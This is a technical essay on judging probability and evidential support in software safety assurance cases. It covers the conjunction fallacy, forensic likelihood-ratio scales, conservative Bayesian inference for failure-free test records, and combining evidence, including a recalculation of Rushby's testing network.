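Sceptics often doubt that people can judge probabilities at all, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the best-known example used to support this doubt. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

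A person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a different explanation, that people evolved to weigh evidence and answer a question about probability with a judgement of support. Invented figures show how the two can diverge. They treat being a bank teller and being a feminist as independent both before and after the description:

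| Claim | Before the description | After it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Linda is a feminist | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Linda is both | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.1 |

The description of Linda supports the claim that she is a feminist bank teller, but not the claim that she is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this from the rule that a higher posterior means a higher confirmation score, but that rule applies only to claims with the same prior, and these two have different priors. Their conclusion still holds because the description raises the probability of the first claim but not of the second.

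Their claim that this refutes the charge of fallacy goes too far, since the students answered a question about probability and got it wrong. *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2008) works out the explanation in detail and shows that it does not depend on the choice of measure. The paper explicitly separates this explanation from the view that there is no fallacy. On this account, people judge support soundly but then give that judgement as their answer to a question about probability.

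Anyone who asks an expert for P(C|E) faces this danger. The expert might give a high figure that reflects how impressive a test report is. Asking about counts seems to help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. The questions about 100 programs are also about counts.

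### Whether people judge support better than probability

If people naturally judge support, it might be better to ask them to judge it directly. The urn experiment by Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez was somewhat encouraging, but it did not compare how accurately people judge support and probability on everyday material.

*Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence* (Tentori, Chater and Crupi, 2016) compared people's judgements of probability with their judgements of evidential impact on the same materials. The impact judgements were more accurate and more consistent over time. They also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements, as one would expect if people start from a sense of support and partly confuse it with probability.

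A small example can show which question someone has answered. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) describe a set of figures in which a third are black and two thirds are white, but half of the circles are black and half are white. Someone draws a figure and reports that it is a circle. Black and white are now equally probable, but the report supports black, whose probability rose from 0.33 to 0.5, and counts against white, whose probability fell from 0.67 to 0.5. An expert who says the circle is "neutral" between the colours is describing the posterior probabilities rather than the support. A team could use an exercise like this before asking experts about software.

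The evidence that support drives the conjunction fallacy is more disputed. Many rival theories predict that people will make the mistake more often when the added detail is probable. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) reports four studies that separated the probability of the detail from the support it receives. In one problem, a person has a degree in violin performance, and participants consider whether this person is an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gives music lessons, or a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is very probable but gets no support from the degree, while giving music lessons is less probable but well supported. The supported details tempted people into the mistake more than the probable ones did. All four studies favoured the explanation based on support.

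Others have challenged this account. In *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012), Schupbach reported three experiments, which included cases where people tended not to commit the fallacy even though all the theory's conditions were met. He concluded that support was at best a weak cause. Tentori and Crupi (2012) replied with new data in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* and argued that his results, properly interpreted, did not undermine their account. More recently, *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identified a confound in the later experiments, where the supported details were also more relevant to the conversation. For example, music lessons are a more obvious thing to mention about a violinist than an umbrella is.

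For an assessor, the cause of the fallacy matters less than the finding that people judged impact more accurately than probability, although nobody has shown that this carries over to engineers judging test campaigns. Treating an intuitive judgement of support as a score on Good's measure is also risky. All the formal measures depend only on the probabilities, but Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, found that people's judgements of support also depend on how sure they are of those probabilities. Two engineers could both put P(E|not-C) at 0.1, one from years of records and the other from a guess, and feel that the same report supports the claim to different degrees.

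### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Forensic scientists have more practice than software assessors at giving likelihood ratios to people who must make a decision. Suppose police find glass on a suspect's jacket that matches a broken window. The scientist estimates how probable the match is if the glass came from the window, and how probable it is if the glass came from somewhere else. The scientist gives the court the ratio of these two probabilities but no prior, and the court combines the ratio with everything else it knows about the case.

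The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this approach in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. Scientists can base the probabilities on data or, where data are scarce, on their own experience, provided they explain the basis. The guideline also gives an example of how to put the ratio into words:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition over the second |
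|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

Forensic scientists estimate the ratio first and then describe it in words, whereas in Assurance 2.0 the words replace the probabilities used to calculate the ratio. The forensic order loses less information because a reader can ask for the number behind "moderate".

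By the same comparison, the coverage tests, with a likelihood ratio of 9, would count as only weak support. The highest finite ratio that the six-word scale can express is 100, which is only on the border between moderate and moderately strong support. It is therefore fair to call evidence that moves an expert from neutral to confident "lukewarm", but the reason is its likelihood ratio of 9, not its value of 0.26 on Keynes's measure.

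Describing a ratio in words may mislead the reader even when the ratio is right. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire and colleagues (2013) found that people told of weak support for guilt sometimes took it as evidence of innocence. A safety report that describes a test as "weak support" should therefore include the ratio and state which claim it favours.

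The most fundamental criticism comes from Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), they argue that Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating your own beliefs with your own likelihood ratio, so it doesn't justify having a juror multiply personal prior odds by a ratio that reflects an expert's opinions. Even an expert with good data has to choose a statistical model, and other reasonable experts might choose differently. Using measurements of glass, Lund and Iyer showed that defensible assumptions can lead to widely different ratios. They want experts to report how the ratio changes across a range of assumptions, from weak to strong.

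Franco Taroni and colleagues had argued against such ranges a year earlier, in *Dismissal of the Illusion of Uncertainty in the Assessment of a Likelihood Ratio* (2016). They held that a personal probability already expresses the expert's uncertainty, so the expert should take everything into account and give a single ratio. This correctly describes what one person believes, but it is less helpful to a second person, who has to decide whether to adopt that belief and cannot tell from the single number how much of it rests on data. Despite the dispute, the 2025 international standard on forensic interpretation, ISO 21043-4, includes the likelihood ratio as a way to evaluate findings under competing propositions.

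Lund and Iyer's objection is stronger in assurance cases, where the expert who supplies the likelihoods often works for the developer and the person who relies on them works for the regulator. A range can show the regulator what to check. Suppose the developer's engineers agree that P(E|C) is 0.9 but think P(E|not-C) could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, depending on how often the coverage tool misreports. The likelihood ratio is then between 3 and 30. For a regulator with a prior of 0.8, the posterior is between 0.92 and 0.99, so if the threshold for acceptance is 0.95, the decision depends on how reliable the tool is. The regulator can ask for a trial of the tool before deciding, but would have had no reason to if given only a single ratio of 9.

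## Handling a counterclaim that covers many possibilities

Engineers who know exactly how often a coverage tool misreports can still disagree about P(E|not-C). "The software contains some unreachable code" covers several situations, and a good coverage report is much more likely in some of them than in others. The likelihood under the counterclaim is an average over the rivals:

P(E|not-C) = P(R1|not-C) × P(E|R1) + P(R2|not-C) × P(E|R2) + ...

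R1, R2 and so on are rivals that do not overlap and together make up the counterclaim. P(R1|not-C) is the first rival's share, meaning how probable that rival is if the claim is false. The shares add up to 1. The figure of 0.1 for the coverage tests could have come from these invented numbers:

| Rival | Share | Chance of reaching the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leftover routine, with sound testing | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
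| A leftover routine that a tester switched on to close the gap | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.054 |
| A branch added by the compiler, with coverage measured on the source code | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.100 |

Suppose a second assessor accepts every figure in the third column but thinks the last two rivals are more common, and gives the three shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. P(E|not-C) is then 0.332, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.7. The two assessors agree about how each kind of faulty program would perform in the tests but disagree about how common each kind is, which is a prior judgement.

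The likelihood ratio does not depend on P(C), which is why assessors who started at 0.5 and 0.98 could agree on a ratio of 9. But they also had to agree on the shares, which are themselves priors. The ratio is therefore not free of priors, although people often present it that way. P(E|C) is likewise an average weighted by shares when the claim can be true in several ways. Statisticians often call a ratio of two such averages a Bayes factor and keep "likelihood ratio" for comparisons between two fully specified hypotheses.

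Part of the counterclaim covers rival hypotheses that nobody has listed. Philosophers call this part the catch-all hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient whose symptoms may come from "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis. Until then, nobody can say how probable the symptoms are under the catch-all.

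An assessor can still put bounds on the ratio. Suppose the catch-all has a share of 0.05 and the listed rivals keep their proportions. The unknown likelihood must be between 0 and 1, so P(E|not-C) is between 0.095 and 0.145, and the ratio is between 6.2 and 9.5. The catch-all matters much more when the evidence looks very strong. If the average likelihood under the listed rivals were only 0.001, the ratio could be anywhere from 18 to about 950.

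### A test record with no failures

The problem is easiest to see when the claim concerns a number. Consider a system that shuts down a reactor when sensors detect a dangerous condition. Its *probability of failure on demand*, p, is the chance that it fails when called on. The developers claim that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and as evidence they offer 46,050 randomly chosen demands that the system handled without a failure. If the demands are independent, the probability of this record for a given p is:

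P(E|p) = (1 − p)^n, where n = 46,050

A system exactly at the limit of 0.0001 would pass all the tests with a probability of 0.01. To get a likelihood ratio, however, the assessor also has to say what p would probably be if the claim were true and what it would probably be if the claim were false. Here are two possible answers:

| p if the claim is true | p if the claim is false | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
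|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0100 | 0.0063 | 1.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.631 | 0.0001 | about 6,300 |

The test record is the same in both rows. On the forensic scale, a ratio of 6,300 would count as strong support, while 1.6 is below the range for even "weak" support.

Real assessors would spread their belief over many values of p. Someone who wants to avoid making a judgement might treat all values as equally probable, but then has to decide how far the range extends. If all values from 0 to 0.0001 are equally probable when the claim is true, P(E|C) is 0.215. The ratio then depends on the highest value allowed when the claim is false:

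| Highest p if the claim is false | P(E\|not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0021 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.00024 | about 890 |
| 1 | 0.0000002 | about 990,000 |

The last row spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. This assumes a 99% chance that a system which misses its target fails more than once in a hundred demands on average, so the row is less neutral than it may look. The tests easily rule out such a bad system, which is why the ratio is as high as 990,000. The even spread also gives the claim a prior of only 1 in 10,000, which the ratio raises to 0.99. An assessor who combined the same ratio with a prior of 0.5 would get 0.999999, but would be using one set of beliefs for the ratio and another for the prior.

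For every spread, P(E|not-C) is below 0.01 and P(E|C) is at least 0.01, because no value of p that the claim allows makes the record less probable than that. The tests therefore always support the claim, but the ratio can be anything from just above 1 to infinity.

### Comparing one value with another

One response is to compare only hypotheses specific enough to need no averaging. The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober are prominent defenders of this view, called *likelihoodism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* says that likelihoodists consider only whether evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. Their central principle, the *law of likelihood*, is that evidence favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable. Royall suggested treating a likelihood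 ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and one above 32 as strong.

For the reactor system, a likelihoodist would compare particular values of p. The record favours 0.00001 over 0.0002 by a factor of 6,300, and it favours 0.0001 over 0.00011 by 1.6. Both statements are correct, and anyone who accepts the formula must accept them. The developers could publish the likelihoods themselves:

| p | Chance of passing all 46,050 tests |
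|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.63 |
| 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.00015 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00010 |

Each additional 0.00005 divides the chance of passing by ten. A regulator can combine this table with its own view of which values are plausible, rather than adopting the developers' view.

But the regulator has to judge the claim that p is at most 0.0001, and Royall accepted that his account cannot handle hypotheses that cover a range, even a simple one-sided range like this. Comparing two values also doesn't show how probable either is. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* illustrates this objection with a tuberculosis test much like the earlier test for a rare disease.

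The claim to objectivity is also weaker than it looks. Sober counts Darwin's argument for common ancestry and Eddington's test of relativity among the successes of the law of likelihood. *QUOL* replies that people do not always agree on likelihoods but do agree on some priors, because these encode historical data. In assurance, a long record of faults in similar systems could give a developer and a regulator a common spread for p. That spread might be less controversial than the assumption that the tests are independent.

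*The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses* (Bickel, 2012) extends the likelihoodist approach to ranges by comparing the likelihoods of the best-fitting value in each range. Under the claim, the best fit to a record without failures is p = 0, which makes the record certain. Under the counterclaim, the best fit is a value just above 0.0001, which gives the record a probability of 0.01. The ratio is therefore 100, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to specify how probability is spread over the values in each range.

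The figure of 100 is therefore a convenient summary of the test, but an assessor should not multiply prior odds by it, because it compares perfect software with software that only just misses the target. An assessor who is sure that software this complex has some faults would give p = 0 no weight. If the best credible value of p were 0.00009, comparing that value with one that only just misses the target would give a ratio of only 1.6.

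### Reporting a range of ratios

Another response is to keep the averages but calculate them for every spread that a reasonable person might hold. If the assessor rules out no spreads, the range runs from 1 to infinity and is useless, so the assessor has to defend some restrictions. Suppose they are these:

- If the claim is true, there is a probability of 0.8 that p is 0.00001 or less.
- If the claim is false, there is a probability of 0.8 that p is 0.0002 or more.

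The ratio is lowest when the belief is placed where it is least favourable to the claim. Under the claim, 0.8 of the belief is then at 0.00001 and 0.2 at 0.0001, so P(E|C) is 0.507. Under the counterclaim, 0.8 is at 0.0002 and 0.2 just above 0.0001, so P(E|not-C) is 0.0021 and the ratio is about 240. The opposite placements give the highest ratio, about 46,000.

This range is wide, but it may be enough for a decision. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is above 0.99 at both ends. With a prior of 0.01, it is 0.71 at one end and 0.998 at the other, so the assessor needs to know more about p before relying on the tests. At the lower end, nearly all of P(E|not-C) comes from the possibility that the system only just misses its target, so that is the possibility to investigate. If missing the target by so little would do little harm, the developers could consider a claim with a looser limit, which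 the same tests would support much more strongly.

### Taking the least favourable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) uses only the pessimistic end of such a range. The assessor states a few beliefs they are willing to defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst answer to the question at hand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, contrast this with robust Bayesian analysis, which examines how far apart the best and worst answers are. With CBI, the assessor asks whether the worst answer is acceptable.

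*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method with a small example. An expert is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005 and says nothing more about p. The problem is to find the probability that the system fails on the next demand.

Before any tests, the worst prior puts each part of the expert's belief at the highest value it allows, with 99% at p = 0.0005 and the remaining 1% at p = 1, a system that always fails. The probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, about 20 times the figure in which the expert was 99% confident. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) had already shown in *Confidence* that, under this worst case, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure for the chance of failure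 on the next demand.

Even one successful test rules out a system that always fails, so after testing the worst prior must put the doubtful 1% somewhere else. Call that value z. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives this probability that the next one fails:

( 0.0005 × 0.99 × (1 − 0.0005)^n + z × 0.01 × (1 − z)^n ) / ( 0.99 × (1 − 0.0005)^n + 0.01 × (1 − z)^n )

The method chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. With 50 tests, three choices give:

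| z | Probability that the next demand fails |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000505 |
| 0.02 | 0.000573 |
| 0.2 | 0.000500 |

If z is 0.2, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so hardly any of the doubt survives. If z is 0.001, the doubt survives but adds little to the risk. The worst value is about 0.02, a system that fails around once in 50 demands and so might well get through 50 tests. Bishop and colleagues proved that no other prior consistent with the expert's one statement gives a worse answer. As the number of tests grows, the answer improves quickly at first:

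| Demands without a failure | Worst-case probability that the next one fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

However many tests succeed, the answer never drops below 0.0005, because nothing the expert has said supports a lower figure. Bishop and colleagues thought real experts would find this too pessimistic, so they also ask the expert for the probability that the system has no faults. An expert might base this on a simple design and a formal proof of correctness, and would probably find it easier to judge than the chance that a faulty system has some tiny p. If the expert puts the probability of no faults at 0.5, the answer after 1,000 tests falls from 0.000504 to 0.000189.

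The same approach works for confidence in a limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves which prior is worst when an assessor has some confidence in a goal stricter than the claim. If an assessor of the reactor system is 50% confident that p is at most 0.00001, and no test fails, the worst prior puts 50% probability at 0.00001 and 50% just above 0.0001. The effective likelihood ratio is then 0.631/0.01 = 63, and confidence in the claim rises to at least 98%. If the assessor began with 10% confidence in the stricter goal, confidence in the claim would rise to at least 88%.

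An assessor who has confidence only in the claimed limit gains nothing from the tests, because the worst prior would put all the assessor's belief in the claim at 0.0001 and all the doubt just above it. The assessor could not use the tests to tell the two apart.

Zhao and colleagues used their theorem to calculate how many miles self-driving cars must travel without a death to give 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated 275 million miles using classical statistics. With CBI, the figure is 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who is only 10% confident.

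The two CBI figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.1 and 171. In the first case, the driving slightly more than doubles the odds, and almost all the confidence comes from whatever justified the initial 90%. CBI makes conservative assumptions about beliefs the assessor leaves unstated, but uses the stated ones unchanged. A reviewer should therefore examine the 90% more closely than the mileage.

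The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose an assessor of the reactor system is 90% confident that p is at most 0.00001. Confidence in the claim is lowest if the remaining 10% of the probability is just above 0.0001. By the formula from Bishop and colleagues, the chance that the next demand fails is highest if that 10% is at about 0.00003, where the claim is true. Using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives too optimistic an answer, so the assessor has to find the worst prior for each question separately.

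### When the tests themselves are in doubt

All these calculations assume that (1 − p)^n is the right formula. It would be wrong if the tests were too easy to be representative, or if a faulty oracle passed every result. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a fault, whether or not the claim is true, and that the system would then pass all the tests whatever p was. With p at 0.00001 under the claim and 0.0002 under the counterclaim, the ratio drops from 6,300 to about 32. Running ten times as many tests would lower it further, to about 1.5. Even a system that met the claim would then have only a 1% chance of passing them all if the tests were sound, so a perfect record would mostly suggest a fault in the tests.

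In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found the same pattern with a fuller model, in which one success can make the next more likely. Their assessors gave such clustering a 5% probability. As failure-free tests accumulated, the conservative confidence in a limit of 0.0001 rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. It would have kept rising towards certainty under the usual assumption that tests are independent. The fall is a worst case, and checking the oracle and the choice of demands can remove much of the doubt that causes it. A team that has already run tens of thousands of tests may gain more from that check than from running more tests.

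### Putting the probability inside the claim

When a case needs explicit numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby say the best approach is to state the probability of failure in the claim itself and justify it by a theory of reliability estimation. For the reactor system, the measured claim would be that the system handled 46,050 demands without a failure. The useful claim would be that p is at most 0.0001, with 99% confidence. A statistical theory would connect the two, with side-claims that the demands were independent and representative of real operation, that the oracle detected every failure, and that the team fixed the number of tests in advance.

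The 99% figure does not depend on a probability distribution for p. It means that for every value of p in the counterclaim, all of which are above 0.0001, the system would have had less than a 1% chance of passing. Reviewers can check each side-claim against records, which is much easier than checking someone's belief about how bad a bad system would be. Industry already works this way to some extent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing and includes a table of how many failure-free demands a given level of reliability requires, although the table is informative, not mandatory.

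An explicit figure gives experts something more definite to dispute and revise than a claim that software is "adequately reliable". The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally supposed to have a p no worse than 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the assessors could claim more reliability for a simpler backup system. Tests after licensing supported the revised figure with high confidence.

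The 99% is still not the probability that the claim is true. A regulator who wants that probability needs a prior for p, and CBI is a good way to supply one without inventing a complete distribution. Stating the probability in the claim also doesn't help with the coverage tests, because nobody has drawn programs with unreachable code at random from a known population. For those tests, the team has to estimate each rival's share and report how the ratio changes as the shares change.

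The team should also write the source of each share beside it, so that a reviewer knows which shares to vary first. As Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025), a reader cannot tell from the number alone how anyone arrived at it.

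## Weighing several pieces of evidence together

The coverage tests are unlikely to be the only evidence about unreachable code. The developers may also run a second test campaign or use static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. How these items of evidence are related determines whether it is correct to score each one separately with Good's measure and add up the scores, as Turing did with his facts about the dead man.

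### When the weights add

The probability of two results is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This is true under the claim and under the counterclaim, so the likelihood ratio for both results is:

P(E1 and E2|C) / P(E1 and E2|not-C) = ( P(E1|C) / P(E1|not-C) ) × ( P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|not-C and E1) )

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The total weight is the weight of E1 plus the weight that E2 has once E1 is known. An assessor can weigh E2 by itself only if knowing E1 would not change its probability, either when the claim is true or when it is false. (Dependence under the claim could happen to cancel dependence under the counterclaim, but nobody should rely on that.)

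The two results may still be related when the assessor does not know whether the claim is true. Suppose each of two test campaigns reaches its target with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and that the campaigns are independent whether the claim is true or false. With a prior of 0.8, the probability that the second campaign reaches its target is initially 0.74. After the first campaign succeeds, this rises to 0.88, because the claim is now more probable. The weights still add, and the combined likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81.

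An assessor who is unsure of a weight can include that uncertainty when adding the weights. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) proposes representing an imprecise weight with a normal curve instead of an interval, partly because normal curves are easy to add when the items are independent. Suppose each of two items has an even chance of having a ratio between 3 and 30. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range of 9 to 900. Good's method gives an even chance that the combined ratio is between about 18 and 460, because the two ratios are unlikely to be both very low or both very high. But if both ratios depend on the same guess about a coverage tool, they will be wrong in the same direction, and the range of 9 to 900 is the right one.

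### Why static analysis may add more than further tests

Independence under the counterclaim is the harder condition to meet, because the counterclaim usually covers several rivals. The earlier list of three rivals for the coverage tests shows what happens to them when the tests succeed:

| Rival | Share before the tests | Chance of reaching the target | Share after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leftover routine, with sound testing | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
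| A leftover routine that a tester switched on | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| A branch added by the compiler, with coverage measured on the source code | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The tests have nearly ruled out the kind of unreachable code they are good at detecting, so if the software does contain unreachable code, it is probably of a kind they miss.

Suppose the team runs a second campaign with new tests but the same methods, and that each kind of program has the same chance of reaching the target as before. If the claim is false, the chance of success is now 0.18 × 0.02 + 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.69, and if the claim is true, it is still 0.9. The second success has a ratio of only 1.3, compared with 9 for the first. Together the campaigns have a ratio of about 12, rather than the 81 we would get by multiplying 9 by 9.

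Suppose the team uses static analysis instead. The tool gives a clean report with probability 0.8 if the software has no unreachable code and 0.2 if it has some, whichever rival is true. A clean report therefore has a ratio of 4, which makes it weaker evidence than the tests when each is taken alone. But its ratio is still 4 after the tests, so it adds far more than a second test campaign would.

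Bloomfield and Rushby derive a similar result for Keynes's measure in their 2022 report. Once E1 is known, the probability that C and E2 are both true has two equivalent forms:

P(C|E1 and E2) × P(E2|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) × P(C|E1)

Dividing both sides by P(E2|E1) × P(C|E1) gives the boost from the second item:

P(C|E1 and E2) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1)

A second result greatly increases confidence in a claim when it would be surprising given only the first result, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that after successful tests, developers should look for different kinds of evidence, such as static analysis, because further successful tests would not be surprising.

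| Second item, after successful coverage tests | Boost | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another test campaign | 1.006 | 1.3 | 0.979 |
| Static analysis | 1.021 | 4.0 | 0.993 |

The boost ranks the two options correctly, but the difference looks tiny because Keynes's measure limits the boost to 1.028 for a claim already at 0.973.

Two different methods can share a weakness. If the static analysis tool reads only the source code, it will probably miss a branch that the compiler added, just as the tests did. If it gives a clean report 80% of the time when such a branch is present, its ratio after the tests falls from 4 to 2.2. The team should therefore check a proposed second item against the rivals that the first one did not rule out.

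### Doubts about the assumptions

A piece of evidence can also depend on an assumption that more evidence of the same kind will not test. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider 4,603 demands that a protection system handles without a failure. These justify 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent real operation and the demands are independent. If an assessor is only 99% sure of those conditions, and cautiously treats the claim as false whenever they fail, the doubt about the claim is:

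0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199

Uncertainty about the assumptions almost doubles the doubt. Further successful tests can reduce the first term, but the total cannot fall below 0.01.

Developers can respond by adding a second line of argument, often called a *leg*, that rests on different assumptions. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each of two legs would justify 90% confidence if its assumption were true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. Two legs give an amount that depends on how often both assumptions are false together, if two sound legs count for no more than one:

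| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 | 89.1% |
| 0 | 90% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing. A chance of 0.01 is what independence would give.

The gain can be larger when one leg is a mathematical proof. Suppose the proof guarantees the claim if its assumption is true, and the assumption again has a 90% chance of being true. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, the test leg alone gives 81% confidence in the claim, the proof leg alone gives 90%, and together they give 98.1%. If the chance that both assumptions are false is 5% instead of 1%, the combined confidence falls to 94.5%.

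Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is often believable. A team that finds its tests did not represent real use has reason to suspect that it misunderstood the system in other ways, for example when it wrote the specification for the proof. They also mention research showing that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, even though scientists around the world were checking one another's work.

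### Rushby's testing network

When items depend on each other in several ways, a Bayesian network can keep track of the calculation. The analyst draws an arrow from each uncertain quantity to those that depend on it directly, and gives each one a table of probabilities. Rushby built a network for the claim that a system is correct, with successful tests as the evidence. The system and the test oracle both derive from a specification, which may be wrong:

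| Quantity | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is correct | None | 0.99 |
| System is correct | Specification correct | 0.99 |
| System is correct | Specification incorrect | 0.50 |
| Reviewers have high confidence that the specification is testable | Specification correct | 0.95 |
| Reviewers have high confidence that the specification is testable | Specification incorrect | 0.20 |

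The oracle is more likely to be correct if the specification is correct and testable:

| | High confidence in testability | Low confidence in testability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Specification incorrect | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The chance that the system passes its tests depends on the system and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 1.00 | 0.50 |
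| Incorrect system | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Before anyone reviews the specification or runs a test, the probability that the system is correct is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 98.51%. Rushby reports that a correct system passes the test with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. The likelihood ratio is only 3.0, so the posterior of 99.49% is barely above the prior.

The tests are weak evidence because an incorrect specification can make both the system and the oracle wrong. Of a million systems like this one, 14,900 would be incorrect, 5,000 of them because of an incorrect specification. The oracle is nearly always bad for those 5,000, so about 35% of incorrect systems have a bad oracle, compared with 3% of correct ones. An assessor who overlooked this connection and used the average of 3.4% for both groups would calculate a ratio of nearly 13 instead of 3.0.

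Rushby then supposes that, before testing begins, reviewers are highly confident that the specification is testable. The chance that an incorrect system passes falls to 13.33%, the chance that a correct one passes rises to 99.45%, and their ratio becomes 7.5. The posterior rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) points out that the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure shows the improvement more clearly, rising from 0.49 to 0.76.

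The review by itself is weak evidence about the system, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Multiplying this by the ratio of 3.0 for the tests gives only about 4, but the ratio for a good review followed by successful tests is 10. The two items are stronger evidence together because the review indicates whether the oracle can be trusted. If the reviewers had low confidence in testability, the same successful tests would have a ratio of only 1.05. This supports a requirement in DO-178C, the guidelines for assuring software in civil aircraft, that developers make sure each low-level requirement can be verified.

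### One entry that changes the answer

The printed tables do not produce Rushby's published results. Recalculating the network from them gives an incorrect system a 13.7% chance of passing, not 33.07%. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. An incorrect system has a correct oracle with probability 0.652 and a bad one with probability 0.348, so its chance of passing is:

0.652 × 0.05 + 0.348 × 0.30 = 0.137

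Changing the last entry from 30% to 6/7, or about 86%, reproduces all eight percentages that Rushby published. Software that scales two entries to add up to 1 would turn 30 and 5 into 6/7 and 1/7, so a mistake in entering the table is one possible explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat the tables and the results in their 2025 report.

| | Rushby's results | Recalculated from the printed tables |
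|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Posterior | 99.49% | 99.79% |
| Incorrect system passes, after a good review | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| Likelihood ratio, after a good review | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Posterior, after a good review | 99.85% | 99.91% |

(Rushby first describes a simpler oracle, which is correct with probability 95% or 2% depending only on the specification. With the printed tables, that version gives 14.1%.)

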